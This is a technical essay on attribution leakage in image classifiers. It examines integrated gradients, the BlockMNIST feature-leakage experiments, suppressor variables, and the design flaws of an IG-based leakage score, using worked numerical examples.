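# Attribution leakage: how much of an image model's attribution falls on irrelevant regions, and whether attribution maps are faithful

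## What an attribution map is, and what it means for a model to use a region

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it contributed to one of a model's outputs. Engineers use these maps to debug image classifiers and to catch predictions based on the wrong part of the image. The maps often put weight where an informed person would expect none, such as on the background or on a patch unrelated to the label. This is called leakage, or spillover.

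Leakage has two possible sources. The classifier may use the background, in which case the map is right and the classifier may need attention. Or the classifier may not use the background, in which case the map is wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, or either of them from side effects of altering the image.

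### Classifiers and logits

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image (150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The results are positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities.

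An attribution method divides up a single number, which someone has to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit of one target class. Explaining the probability instead changes the map, because the probability of "cat" depends on every logit, and a pixel can raise it just by lowering the logit for "dog". *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the softmax also multiplies the gradient of the target logit by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. At a probability of 99%, that factor is about 0.01.

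### The input gradient

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the logit would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Pixels are then ranked by the absolute value of their derivatives. This ranking assumes that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction, which is not mathematically guaranteed. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*

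One reason for doubt is that a gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no attribution, even though setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

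### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that the same paper introduced, avoids this by collecting gradients along a whole route instead of at its end point:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

F is the output to explain, x is the image and i is the index of a pixel. The 2017 paper defined the method for an output between 0 and 1; Miglani and colleagues apply it to the logit. The image x′ is the baseline, a reference that stands for absent features. As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, every pixel brightens in proportion from black to its final value. The integral averages the pixel's gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

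In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the exact value.

IG has a property called completeness. The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a route gives the total climb. It also provides a check on the arithmetic: if the attributions miss that difference, m is too small. In the one-input network above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is exactly the rise in the output. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision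 Gradients*, print 2 for this case, but completeness rules that out.)

The 2017 paper also gives an example with two pixels, in which F is the smaller of the two pixel values, the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 3). Along the path, the pixels have the values α and 3α. Pixel 1 is always the smaller, so F equals pixel 1, and the gradient is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2. The attributions are therefore 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. Their sum equals F(1, 3) − F(0, 0) = 1, so completeness holds. Yet blanking pixel 2, which has no attribution, lowers the output from 1 to 0.

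A different rule, the Shapley–Shubik value from the theory of cost sharing, gives each of these pixels 1/2. These attributions also sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Completeness fixes only the total, not how it is divided among pixels or how large any single attribution can be. For example, two neighbouring pixels with attributions of 5 and −5 together add nothing to the sum, but both show up strongly in the map.

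The baseline is also a choice. The advice in the 2017 paper is to pick an image that scores near zero and contains no signal. Black is the standard choice, though random noise would also qualify. Sarpong and Commey list others in use, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. Changing the baseline changes what the image is compared with, and the choice of baseline and path can itself produce leakage.

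### Occlusion, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Occlusion doesn't use gradients. It covers part of the image, usually with a grey box, runs the classifier again and records how much the score changes.

Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map has only the layer's resolution. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the grid has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can locate a hand but not the edges of its fingers.

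Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it while keeping the total constant. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can assign different maps to two networks that compute the same function.

Methods built on such different rules often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it. If one method puts weight on the background and another doesn't, deciding which is right requires a standard outside the maps.

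### Informativeness and reliance

A region can "matter" because it is informative or because the model relies on it. A region is informative if seeing it would improve a guess at the label, and this is a fact about the data rather than the model. The trained model relies on a region if changing the region changes the model's output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the same distinction and warns that people read maps of a model's behaviour as though they were findings about the data.

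A model can rely on an input that is uninformative on its own. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two inputs. The label z is either 1 or −1. The first input is the label plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than chance, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly because the subtraction removes the noise. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. In a photograph, a strip of wall beside the object might be one. The wall's appearance doesn't depend on the object's class, but it shows how bright the lamp was, and a classifier that corrects for the lamp's brightness will classify the object more accurately.

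Because this model is linear, IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input an attribution equal to its weight times its change from the baseline. So x₁ gets z + η and x₂ gets −η. With z = 1 and η = 0.5, the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1. The −0.5 counts as leakage because x₂ carries no information about the label. It is also correct, because setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

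The effect also occurs when the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. Wilming and colleagues analyse the case where each input has its own Gaussian noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier then weights x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, so it uses the uninformative input, x₂, whenever c isn't zero. For the variances they plot (0.8 and 0.5), a correlation of 0.8 would make the optimal weights almost equal in size, so relying this heavily on x₂ would not be a sign of poor training.

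A model can also ignore an informative input. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both equal the label in every training example, and that the trained model computes f = x₁. Changing x₂ never changes the output, even though x₂ predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Photographs often contain similar redundancy. For example, horses are often photographed in fields, so both the horse and the field can help predict the label "horse".

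Researchers disagree about which of these properties a map should track. Wilming and colleagues count attribution on a suppressor as a failure of the method, because under their definition a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) agrees and adds that a method that can't distinguish suppressors from associated features can't be used to answer questions about confounding either. That seems a fair criticism if the goal is to learn about a disease from a classifier's maps, but it is the wrong standard for predicting what the classifier will do when the wall is repainted. The output will change, and a map that gave the wall no attribution would not have shown that the output depends on it.

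Reliance is also imprecise, because it depends on how the region is changed. In the two-pixel example, lowering pixel 2 from 3 to 2 does nothing, while lowering it to 0 eliminates the output. The kind of replacement matters as well as the amount. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network has usually never seen a grey box in training, so its response to one may reflect the unfamiliarity of the box more than the loss of what it covers.

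### Faithfulness

A map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relies on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a map to find all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map can therefore fail by omitting a region that the model uses or by giving weight to one that it ignores. The IG map that gives pixel 2 no attribution is an example of omission if we test reliance by blanking pixels. Leakage is evidence of unfaithfulness only when the model ignores the region that receives the attribution.

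Wilming and colleagues complain that "faithful" is used in many loose senses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a paper on text models, gives one of the more exact definitions. It defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance, and sets two conditions. The scores must predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. A classifier trained only on whole photographs fails the second condition if the intervention covers parts of the image with grey boxes, however well the scores predict its responses. On this definition, it makes little sense to call a map faithful without naming the interventions.

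None of this is visible in the map itself. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and notes that an explanation can have either without the other. A method that only traced the edges in a photograph would outline the object clearly for any classifier, even an untrained one. A faithful map can also look wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which IG also highlights the leaf, which may well help a classifier to recognise a butterfly.

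In medicine the difference can affect a diagnosis. The public ISIC archive of skin-lesion photographs has coloured calibration patches in 46% of its benign images and in none of its malignant ones. When Nauta and colleagues pasted such patches beside malignant lesions, the share that a standard classifier recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. A map confined to the lesion would reassure a dermatologist, but it would be false for this classifier. *CAMEO* (2026) describes newer skin-lesion classifiers that similarly use the surrounding skin tone, or the ruler that clinicians place next to lesions that worry them.

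## The BlockMNIST experiments: attribution on a block that carries no information

Nobody knows exactly which pixels in a photograph are informative, so nobody can measure exactly how much of an attribution map is leakage. Artificial images avoid this problem because their maker decides where the information goes. Shah and colleagues (2021) created an artificial dataset, BlockMNIST, and used it to show that the gradients of a nearly perfect classifier can highlight a region that carries no information about the label. They called this effect feature leakage.

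In a workshop version of the paper, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli first studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, two collections of photographs with ten classes each. Using a retraining test called DiffROAR, they found that the pixels with the largest gradients often predicted the label worse than the pixels with the smallest. Their released code still calls this "feature inversion in gradients". They used BlockMNIST to look for the cause in images where they knew in advance which parts were relevant to the label.

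### The images

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, white on black, each 28 by 28 pixels. A BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of that size, which makes 1,568 pixels in all. The signal block is an MNIST digit, either 0 or 1, which is also the label. The null block contains a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, whatever the label. The digit is placed at random, on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the other half.

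The design copies two properties of photographs, in which objects vary in position from one picture to the next and share simple patterns, such as edges, with their surroundings. The lines of the null block resemble the strokes of a digit but carry no information about which digit is in the image.

The null block does reveal that the digit is in the other half. A classifier could use this to locate the digit, much as the classifier in the earlier example used a strip of wall to correct for the lamp. So the design guarantees that the null block carries no information about the label, but whether a trained classifier relies on the block has to be tested experimentally.

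### Blanking the null block

Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18, which is a convolutional network with 18 layers, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next, on these images. They trained each kind of network in the standard way and also adversarially, on images altered slightly to raise the loss. All of these networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly.

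A classifier this accurate must be using the digit, since the null block carries no information about the label, but it might respond to the null block as well. The accuracy therefore doesn't quite establish the authors' conclusion that the predictions are based solely on the digit. Their next check is better evidence. They set every pixel of the null block to zero and ran the networks again, and the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. Zero is black, the usual background of an MNIST digit, so this is probably a gentler change than covering part of a photograph with a grey box. Still, none of the training images had an empty half.

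For the standard ResNet18 and the standard MLP, the input gradient highlighted the null block as well as the digit in image after image, while for the adversarially trained versions it highlighted only the digit. Erasing the null block almost never changes the standard networks' predictions, so the large gradients there don't mean that the networks need the block.

This argument has a gap, because the blanking check looked at the predicted class, while a gradient measures how sensitive a logit is to the input. If the logit for "0" is 10 and the logit for "1" is −10, the first could drop to 6 without changing the predicted class. The check therefore shows that the predicted class hardly ever depends on the null block, but the logits might still depend on it.

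### The feature leakage hypothesis

Shah and colleagues propose that the gradient for one image also reflects where the signal lies in other images. When the digit is on top, the network still contains units that detect the strokes of a digit at the bottom, because half of the training images required them. Brightening a few bottom pixels in the shape of a 0 would activate those units and change the logit. The gradient measures this response to small changes, so it is large in the bottom half even though no digit is there. Shah and colleagues write that gradients "leak digit-like features into the null block".

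They tested this with a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, which uses the same digits and null pattern but always puts the digit on top and the null block at the bottom. If the pattern itself attracted the gradient, perhaps because its lines look like strokes, the effect should have remained. Instead, it disappeared, and the gradients of both standard networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block.

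This control depends on the ResNet18 not reading digits at the bottom. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so one that learned to read digits at the top might also read them at the bottom, and its gradient would then be large there. But networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top reached 100% accuracy with the digit on top and only about 55% with the digit at the bottom, where guessing would give 50%. According to the paper, a ResNet can treat the two positions differently because a unit near its end takes in a large part of the image, and such networks can learn absolute positions from the image's borders.

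The networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top couldn't classify a digit in the lower half, and their gradients there were small, whereas the networks trained on the original BlockMNIST could classify a digit in either half, and their gradients were large in both. In each case the gradient fits what the network would do if a digit appeared there. It is a mistake to read it as showing what the network used in this particular image. The authors more or less agree. They say that the gradient's response to such counterfactual changes seems natural in hindsight, but warn that people will misread it as a sign that the null patch is highly relevant to the prediction.

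The effect doesn't depend on the choice of digits. It also appeared with 2 against 4, 3 against 7, and all ten digits as ten classes, and each time it went away when the digit was always at the top. The unexpected gradients must come from training rather than from the random initial weights, because on four standard image datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before it and uncorrelated with them.

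### The fraction of top-ranked pixels in the null block

To compare networks by more than looking at maps, Shah and colleagues used what they call a proxy metric for leakage. It ranks the pixels of an image by attribution, keeps the top k percent, and computes the fraction of these that lie in the null block:

$$\text{leakage}_k(x) = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap N(x)|}{|T_k(x)|}$$

Here T_k(x) is the set of top-ranked pixels and N(x) is the set of pixels in the null block. The metric is the average of this fraction over the test images. For example, the top 10% of a BlockMNIST image is 157 pixels. If 55 of them lie in the null block, the fraction is 0.35. The null block is half of the image, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

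By this measure, the gradients of standard networks leaked much more than those of adversarially trained networks at several values of k. The gradients of standard networks trained on BlockMNIST also leaked much more than those of standard networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top, and both results agree with the maps.

Like all rankings, the measure ignores the size of the attributions. Suppose a map puts 99% of its weight on 100 pixels of the digit and spreads the remaining 1% over the null block. At k = 10%, the other 57 top-ranked pixels are null pixels with tiny attributions, and the map scores 0.36. For k above 50%, the selection must include some null pixels whatever the map looks like, and at k = 80% the lowest possible score is 0.375. So the measure is good for comparing two networks at the same small k, but it doesn't measure how much attribution leaks. The later leakage score uses the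 sizes of IG attributions for that purpose.

### Five other attribution methods

The hypothesis is about gradients, but Shah and colleagues also tested whether five more elaborate methods avoid the problem on the same networks. Three were IG, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion, which they ran with patches of 5 and 10 pixels. The fourth, Guided Backprop, computes a gradient but discards every negative signal at the ReLU units on the way back through the network. The fifth, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients, and they ran it at three noise levels.

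All five methods highlighted the null block along with the digit on the standard MLP and the standard ResNet18. When networks were trained on BlockMNIST-Top or trained adversarially, only LRP still highlighted the null block.

LRP failed only on the ResNet18. In some images it highlighted only the null block and not the digit that determined the answer. It also highlighted the null block for the ResNet18 trained on BlockMNIST-Top. The hypothesis predicts no leakage there, because the digit never appeared at the bottom during training, and the other four methods found none. LRP worked normally on the MLP trained on the same images. This suggests that the failure comes from how LRP divides up the score in a ResNet rather than from anything the classifier learned.

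The occlusion maps deserve more attention than they have had, because occlusion measures changes in the score directly instead of estimating them from gradients. If the null block shows up in an occlusion map, then covering parts of it changed the score. This is compatible with the blanking check, in which erasing the whole block almost never changed the prediction. The changes may have been too small to alter the class, or parts of the block may push the score in opposite directions and cancel when erased together. The maps show only where the score changed most, not how large the change was.

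### Theorem 1

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. An input consists of d blocks of numbers, and its label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal, a fixed vector of length 1 multiplied by y. Every block also contains a little random noise, with a scale η below 1/(10d). The blocks in the first half are "task-relevant" because each holds the signal in some inputs. The blocks in the second half contain only noise.

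The classifier is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. Chizat and Bach had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, meaning one that, for a fixed total size of its weights, keeps the least certain training example as far as possible on the correct side of the decision boundary. There is a max-margin classifier whose input gradient, for every input, has the same non-zero length on each task-relevant block and is zero on each noise block (Theorem 1). The theorem is about the gradient of the loss, but this is the gradient of the logit times a single number, so the pattern is the same for both.

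The smallest interesting case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Every input then has a single 1 or −1 somewhere in its first five coordinates and zeros everywhere else. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, S+1) - \max(0,\, 1-S), \qquad S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

For S between −1 and 1, neither maximum is cut off at zero, so f is 2S. An input with a 1 scores 2 and an input with a −1 scores −2, so the classifier is always right.

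At the input with x₁ = 1 and all else zero, the gradient is equal on the first five coordinates, because raising any of them raises S by the same amount. (S is exactly 1 here, where the slope of f changes from 2 to 1. Software has to pick a value for the slope at this corner, but it picks the same one for all five.) The last five coordinates don't enter f, so their gradient is zero. The gradient map therefore has four false positives and doesn't show which of the first five coordinates holds the 1.

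The paper's comparison of BlockMNIST's null block to the noise blocks is misleading, because under the theorem the noise blocks receive no gradient. The four empty coordinates are a closer match because, like the half of a BlockMNIST image that contains the null block, they lack the signal in this input but contain it in others. The noise blocks are more like the bottom half of BlockMNIST-Top, where the signal never appears.

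As with the images, the gradient describes the function correctly. If we put a −1 into the empty x₂, S falls to 0 and the output drops from 2 to 0, so the classifier is sensitive to x₂. Blanking x₂ doesn't change the output, but only because x₂ was already zero.

The theorem guarantees only that such a max-margin classifier exists, and it covers only infinitely wide networks. Experiments on the ten-coordinate data tested what real training produces. MLPs with 10,000 hidden units reached 100% accuracy, and their gradients gave equal weight to all five task-relevant coordinates, as the theorem suggested. Linear models did the same, but this was unavoidable because a linear model's gradient is identical for every input. An MLP's gradient can vary with the input, so it could have picked out the right coordinate each time, but standard training didn't produce such a gradient.

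### Why integrated gradients fail on a brightly drawn null block

IG removes the leakage in the ten-coordinate problem. With an all-zero baseline, the path to the input raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves the other coordinates at 0. The slope of f along this path is 2 for each of the first five coordinates. IG multiplies each coordinate's average slope by its change, so x₁ gets 2 × 1 = 2 and the empty coordinates get 2 × 0 = 0. The attributions add up to 2, as completeness requires.

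Yet IG did leak on the BlockMNIST images. In the ten-coordinate example, the empty coordinates equal the baseline, so multiplying by the change from the baseline removes their gradient. *Null importance* (2026) describes the same effect on ordinary MNIST digits for Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient at the input by that change. This method's maps are clearer because it plays down pixels close to the zero baseline. In BlockMNIST, however, white lines run through the null block. White pixels differ as much as possible from a black baseline, so the multiplication leaves their gradient at full strength. Only the black pixels between the lines get an IG attribution of exactly zero.

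The ten-coordinate classifier can show this too. We keep x₁ = 1 and add a pattern in two of the empty coordinates, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = −0.5. The pattern is uninformative if it is the same for both labels, and it leaves S at 1. The slope along the path from zero is again 2, and the attributions are now as follows.

| Coordinate | Value | IG attribution |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (signal) | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ (pattern) | 0.5 | 1 |
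| x₃ (pattern) | −0.5 | −1 |
| x₄, x₅ (empty) | 0 | 0 |

Completeness still holds, since the attributions sum to 2. Blanking the whole pattern leaves the output at 2, so by that test the classifier doesn't rely on the pattern, although half of the total absolute attribution falls on it. But blanking x₂ alone lowers S to 0.5 and the output to 1, and blanking x₃ alone raises the output to 2.5. So the classifier responds to each part of the pattern, but their effects cancel. An occlusion patch that covered only one part would change the output a lot.

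Something similar may happen in the BlockMNIST networks. Pixel values there are never negative, but white lines can meet positive weights in one place and negative weights in another, so their contributions can still cancel. This would explain why the null block receives attribution under IG and occlusion even though blanking it entirely makes almost no difference. Another possible explanation is that the null block shifts the logits modestly, but not enough to change the class.

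### Why adversarial training reduces the leakage

The classifier f is easy to attack. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.35, lowering the first five by that amount brings S from 1 to −0.75 and flips the predicted class. The attack succeeds because f adds up small changes in the empty coordinates. A classifier that withstands it has to ignore such changes, so its gradient in those coordinates is zero.

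Shah and colleagues suggest a formula for the classifier that adversarial training finds in this setting. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[\max(0,\, 3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\, -3x_i - 1)\right]$$

Each coordinate now contributes nothing until its absolute value exceeds 1/3. At the input with x₁ = 1 and the rest zero, the gradient is 3 on x₁ and 0 everywhere else. Under the attack above, x₁ falls to 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while the four empty coordinates fall to −0.35 and contribute −0.05 each. The total is 0.75, so the input is still classified correctly.

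A lemma proves that this gradient picks out the right coordinate, but it is only a conjecture that adversarial training leads to g. As printed, the conjecture can't be quite right. The authors state it for attacks of a size close to 0.5, but with ten coordinates g already fails against attacks larger than 0.4, whereas a classifier with its thresholds at 1/2 would survive them. The experimental evidence is stronger. MLPs that the authors trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 per coordinate did highlight only the coordinate with the signal.

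Thresholds reduce leakage less when the pattern is bright. With x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = −0.5 as before, IG on g assigns 2 to the signal and 0.5 and −0.5 to the pattern. That is half the leakage of f. Some remains because the pattern is strong enough to cross the thresholds.

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with IG in place of the gradient and also found that adversarial training reduces leakage without eliminating it. Leakage fell only slightly when the training used FGSM, an attack that takes a single step, and much further when it used PGD, which takes several. Some other techniques that made the networks harder to attack barely reduced leakage, and Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is "not a sufficient condition" for suppressing it.

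### Does the classifier use the null block?

Researchers have interpreted leakage in these images in opposite ways. Shah and colleagues treat it as a fault of the maps, because the networks' predictions hold up without the null block. Yang and colleagues instead blame the network, which in their view gives importance to irrelevant features to improve its accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) likewise takes IG attributions on the null block as a sign that the network wrongly uses the block in its decision, and tries to repair the network.

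The 2021 paper's reading of the network's decision is better supported, because it rests on an intervention. The other two papers infer reliance on the null block from attribution maps, whose faithfulness is in question. A gain in accuracy is also hard to believe, since the null block contains no information about the label and removing it changes almost none of the predictions. But the 2021 paper's own occlusion maps are evidence that the standard networks' logits respond to parts of the null block, and those who want to repair the network could fairly cite them.

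One could settle much of this by recording the logits before and after blanking the whole null block, then again after blanking pieces of it. Large changes in both cases would mean that the logits depend on the block even though the class doesn't. If the logits changed much only when pieces were blanked, the block's contributions would be cancelling out, as they do in the ten-coordinate example.

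## Scoring leakage with integrated gradients

Maps and pixel rankings show that standard networks leak on BlockMNIST, but neither measures how much attribution lands on the null block. Yang and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2024. The score is the length of the vector of IG attributions for all the pixels in the null block, averaged over the images. Their standard network, an MLP with two hidden layers, scored 3.657. Three of the same authors reused the score in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, where the standard network scored 3.597.

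Both networks classified just over 99% of the test images correctly. The details of the computation determine whether 3.6 is a lot of leakage and whether it is evidence that the networks use the null block.

### The formula

Yang and colleagues print the score as

$$M_{\text{leakage}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{nrob}} \sim D}\left\| x_{\text{nrob}} \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha \cdot x_{\text{nrob}};\, \theta)}{\partial x_{\text{nrob}}}\, d\alpha \right\|_2$$

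The subscript "nrob" is short for "non-robust", their term for features that a network should not depend on. Here, x_nrob means the pixels of the null block. The network is f, its weights are θ, and 𝔼 is the average over images.

To compute the score for one image, we run IG on the null pixels, brightening them in small steps from zero to their final values. The formula has no separate term for the baseline because the baseline is zero. We then take the L2 norm of the 784 attributions, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, so attributions of 3 and −4 on two pixels would give a score of 5. Finally, we average the scores over the test images. Yang and colleagues placed the null blocks at random during training but fixed their positions in the test images, so they scored every network on the same images.

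They chose the norm because the attributions of the null block "should ideally be zero", so any departure from zero counts as leakage. Squaring discards the signs, so a pixel that lowers the logit adds as much to the score as one that raises it by the same amount. Positive and negative attributions therefore can't cancel, either within an image or in the average over images.

The black pixels between the lines of the null pattern add nothing to the score as long as zero means black. If the images are standardised first, as is common, zero becomes a shade of grey and the black pixels receive attributions too. The norm also depends on resolution. If we split each pixel into four and give each a quarter of the original attribution, the total attribution stays the same but the score halves. So leakage scores from images of different sizes aren't comparable.

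### Why integrated gradients and not plain gradients

Yang and colleagues rejected the plain input gradient because the output can saturate, or flatten, which is why the gradient was zero in the earlier one-input network. Saturation is a good reason to distrust a small gradient, but the gradients in BlockMNIST's null block were large and revealed the leakage without IG. IG is more useful for measuring the size of the leakage. A gradient is a rate, in units of logit per unit of brightness, whereas an IG attribution is in the same units as the logit, and by completeness the attributions sum to an actual change in the output.

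Shah and colleagues cite checks by other researchers that IG failed and plain gradients passed. IG's maps of images stayed the same after the researchers randomised the model or the labels. Yang and colleagues used IG with a reference image of zeros for white digits on black. They switched to SmoothGrad for the CIFAR-10 photographs because they considered it unclear what the reference image for a natural photograph should be.

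### What the digit block holds along the path

The network needs a whole image as its input, but the printed formula scales only the null pixels. It doesn't specify what the digit's half of the image contains while the null block brightens. The digit could brighten along with the null block, be fully present throughout, or be absent.

A small function illustrates how much this matters (nobody trained it, and the same goes for the other worked examples below). Let s be the signal, n the null feature, and

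$$f(s, n) = \max(0,\, s + n - 1)$$

At the image (1, 1) the output is 1.

If both features scale together, the function along the path is max(0, 2α − 1). Its slope with respect to n is 0 until α reaches 1/2 and 1 after that, which averages to 1/2, so n scores 0.5. If only n scales and s stays at 1, the function is α and its slope is 1 throughout, so n scores 1. If s stays at 0 instead, the function is max(0, α − 1), which is 0 along the whole path, so n scores 0.

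| What changes along the path | Start (s, n) | End (s, n) | Score of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| n only, with s present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| n only, with s absent | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| s only, with n present | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Every row uses the same function, but the score of the function's null feature ranges from zero to the entire output, depending on a choice that the formula doesn't specify.

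Sundararajan and colleagues explain such differences in general terms. Each path that moves the features steadily from the baseline to the image gives a set of attributions that satisfies completeness, but the sets can differ. Here, raising s before n attributes the whole output of 1 to n, while raising n first attributes it all to s. IG uses the straight line, the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally, so it splits the output in half. Equal treatment is attractive when nothing distinguishes the features, but in a study of leakage we know in advance that one is the signal and the other is not.

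Some evidence supports each of the three ways of computing the score. Taken literally, f(α · x_nrob) is the network's output for an input that contains only the dimmed null features, which would mean that the digit is absent. But earlier in the 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues use f(x_nrob) to mean the drop in the logit when they remove x_nrob from the complete image. If they kept to that shorthand, the digit is present. The paper's attribution maps also cover both halves of the image, so the simplest program would run IG on the whole image and keep the null half. Both blocks would then brighten together.

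The text of the two papers doesn't settle which path was used. The 2026 paper cites the 2024 paper for the score and doesn't repeat the formula. Yang and colleagues released their code as input_density_reg, and the lines that build the partly brightened images would show the path. Until someone checks them, 3.657 can't be tied to a particular path, and a new implementation of the formula may not reproduce it.

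Keeping the digit present seems the best way to test whether the network uses the null block. The path then runs from the image with the null block blanked to the original image, the same two images used in the blanking test of Shah and colleagues. The 2026 paper uses a similar path to decide which layer of a network to edit. It integrates from a corrupted image to a cleaned copy of the same image, so that the attributions add up to the effect of the cleaning. If the null block is the corruption, this is the digit-present path in reverse.

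### A baseline that keeps the null pattern

In the last row of the table, the baseline is an image with the null pattern but no digit, instead of an all-black image. Since n has the same value at both ends of the path, its attribution is zero.

For any network, a baseline that contains the null pattern gives a leakage score of zero, however strongly the network depends on the pattern. In the example, f does depend on it, because setting n to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

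This baseline meets the usual requirements, since the image (0, 1) has an output of exactly 0 and contains no signal. It is arguably the better baseline for explaining which digit the network recognised, because it differs from the image only in the digit. With a black baseline, the attributions instead describe the effect of everything that isn't black. A leakage score therefore depends on both the network and the baseline, and a score of zero means little unless the baseline removes the null pattern.

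### Contributions that cancel

With more than one null pixel, the norm causes a separate problem. Let there be two null features, and let

$$f(s, n_1, n_2) = s + 2(n_1 - n_2)$$

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. The function is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere, and on all three paths from zero n₁ gets an attribution of 2 × 1 = 2 and n₂ gets −2 × 1 = −2. The leakage score is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. Yet removing both null features leaves the output at 1.

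As in the ten-coordinate classifier, each part matters on its own (removing n₁ alone lowers the output to −1), but the two effects cancel.

BlockMNIST uses the same null pattern in every image, which corresponds to n₁ = n₂ = 1. We can then replace the 2 in the function with any number k without changing any output on the dataset, because f equals s whatever k is. The leakage score, however, is 1.41 times the absolute value of k, so it is 0 when k = 0 and 283 when k = 200. Two networks could therefore give the same output on every image in the dataset and have very different leakage scores.

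Training could plausibly produce such weights, because the network must also be able to recognize a digit in the pixels that the null pattern covers.

### The scale of the logits, and the choice of logit

Linearity is one of the axioms on which Sundararajan and colleagues base IG. It implies that multiplying a network's output by a constant multiplies every attribution by the same constant. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves every logit, so it also halves the leakage score. In the example with two null features, the score drops from 2.83 to 1.41, and the standard MLP's score would drop from 3.657 to about 1.83. The predictions stay the same because the largest logit is still the largest, but the network becomes less confident. With two classes, for example, halving logits of 2 and 0 lowers the first class's probability from 88% to 73%.

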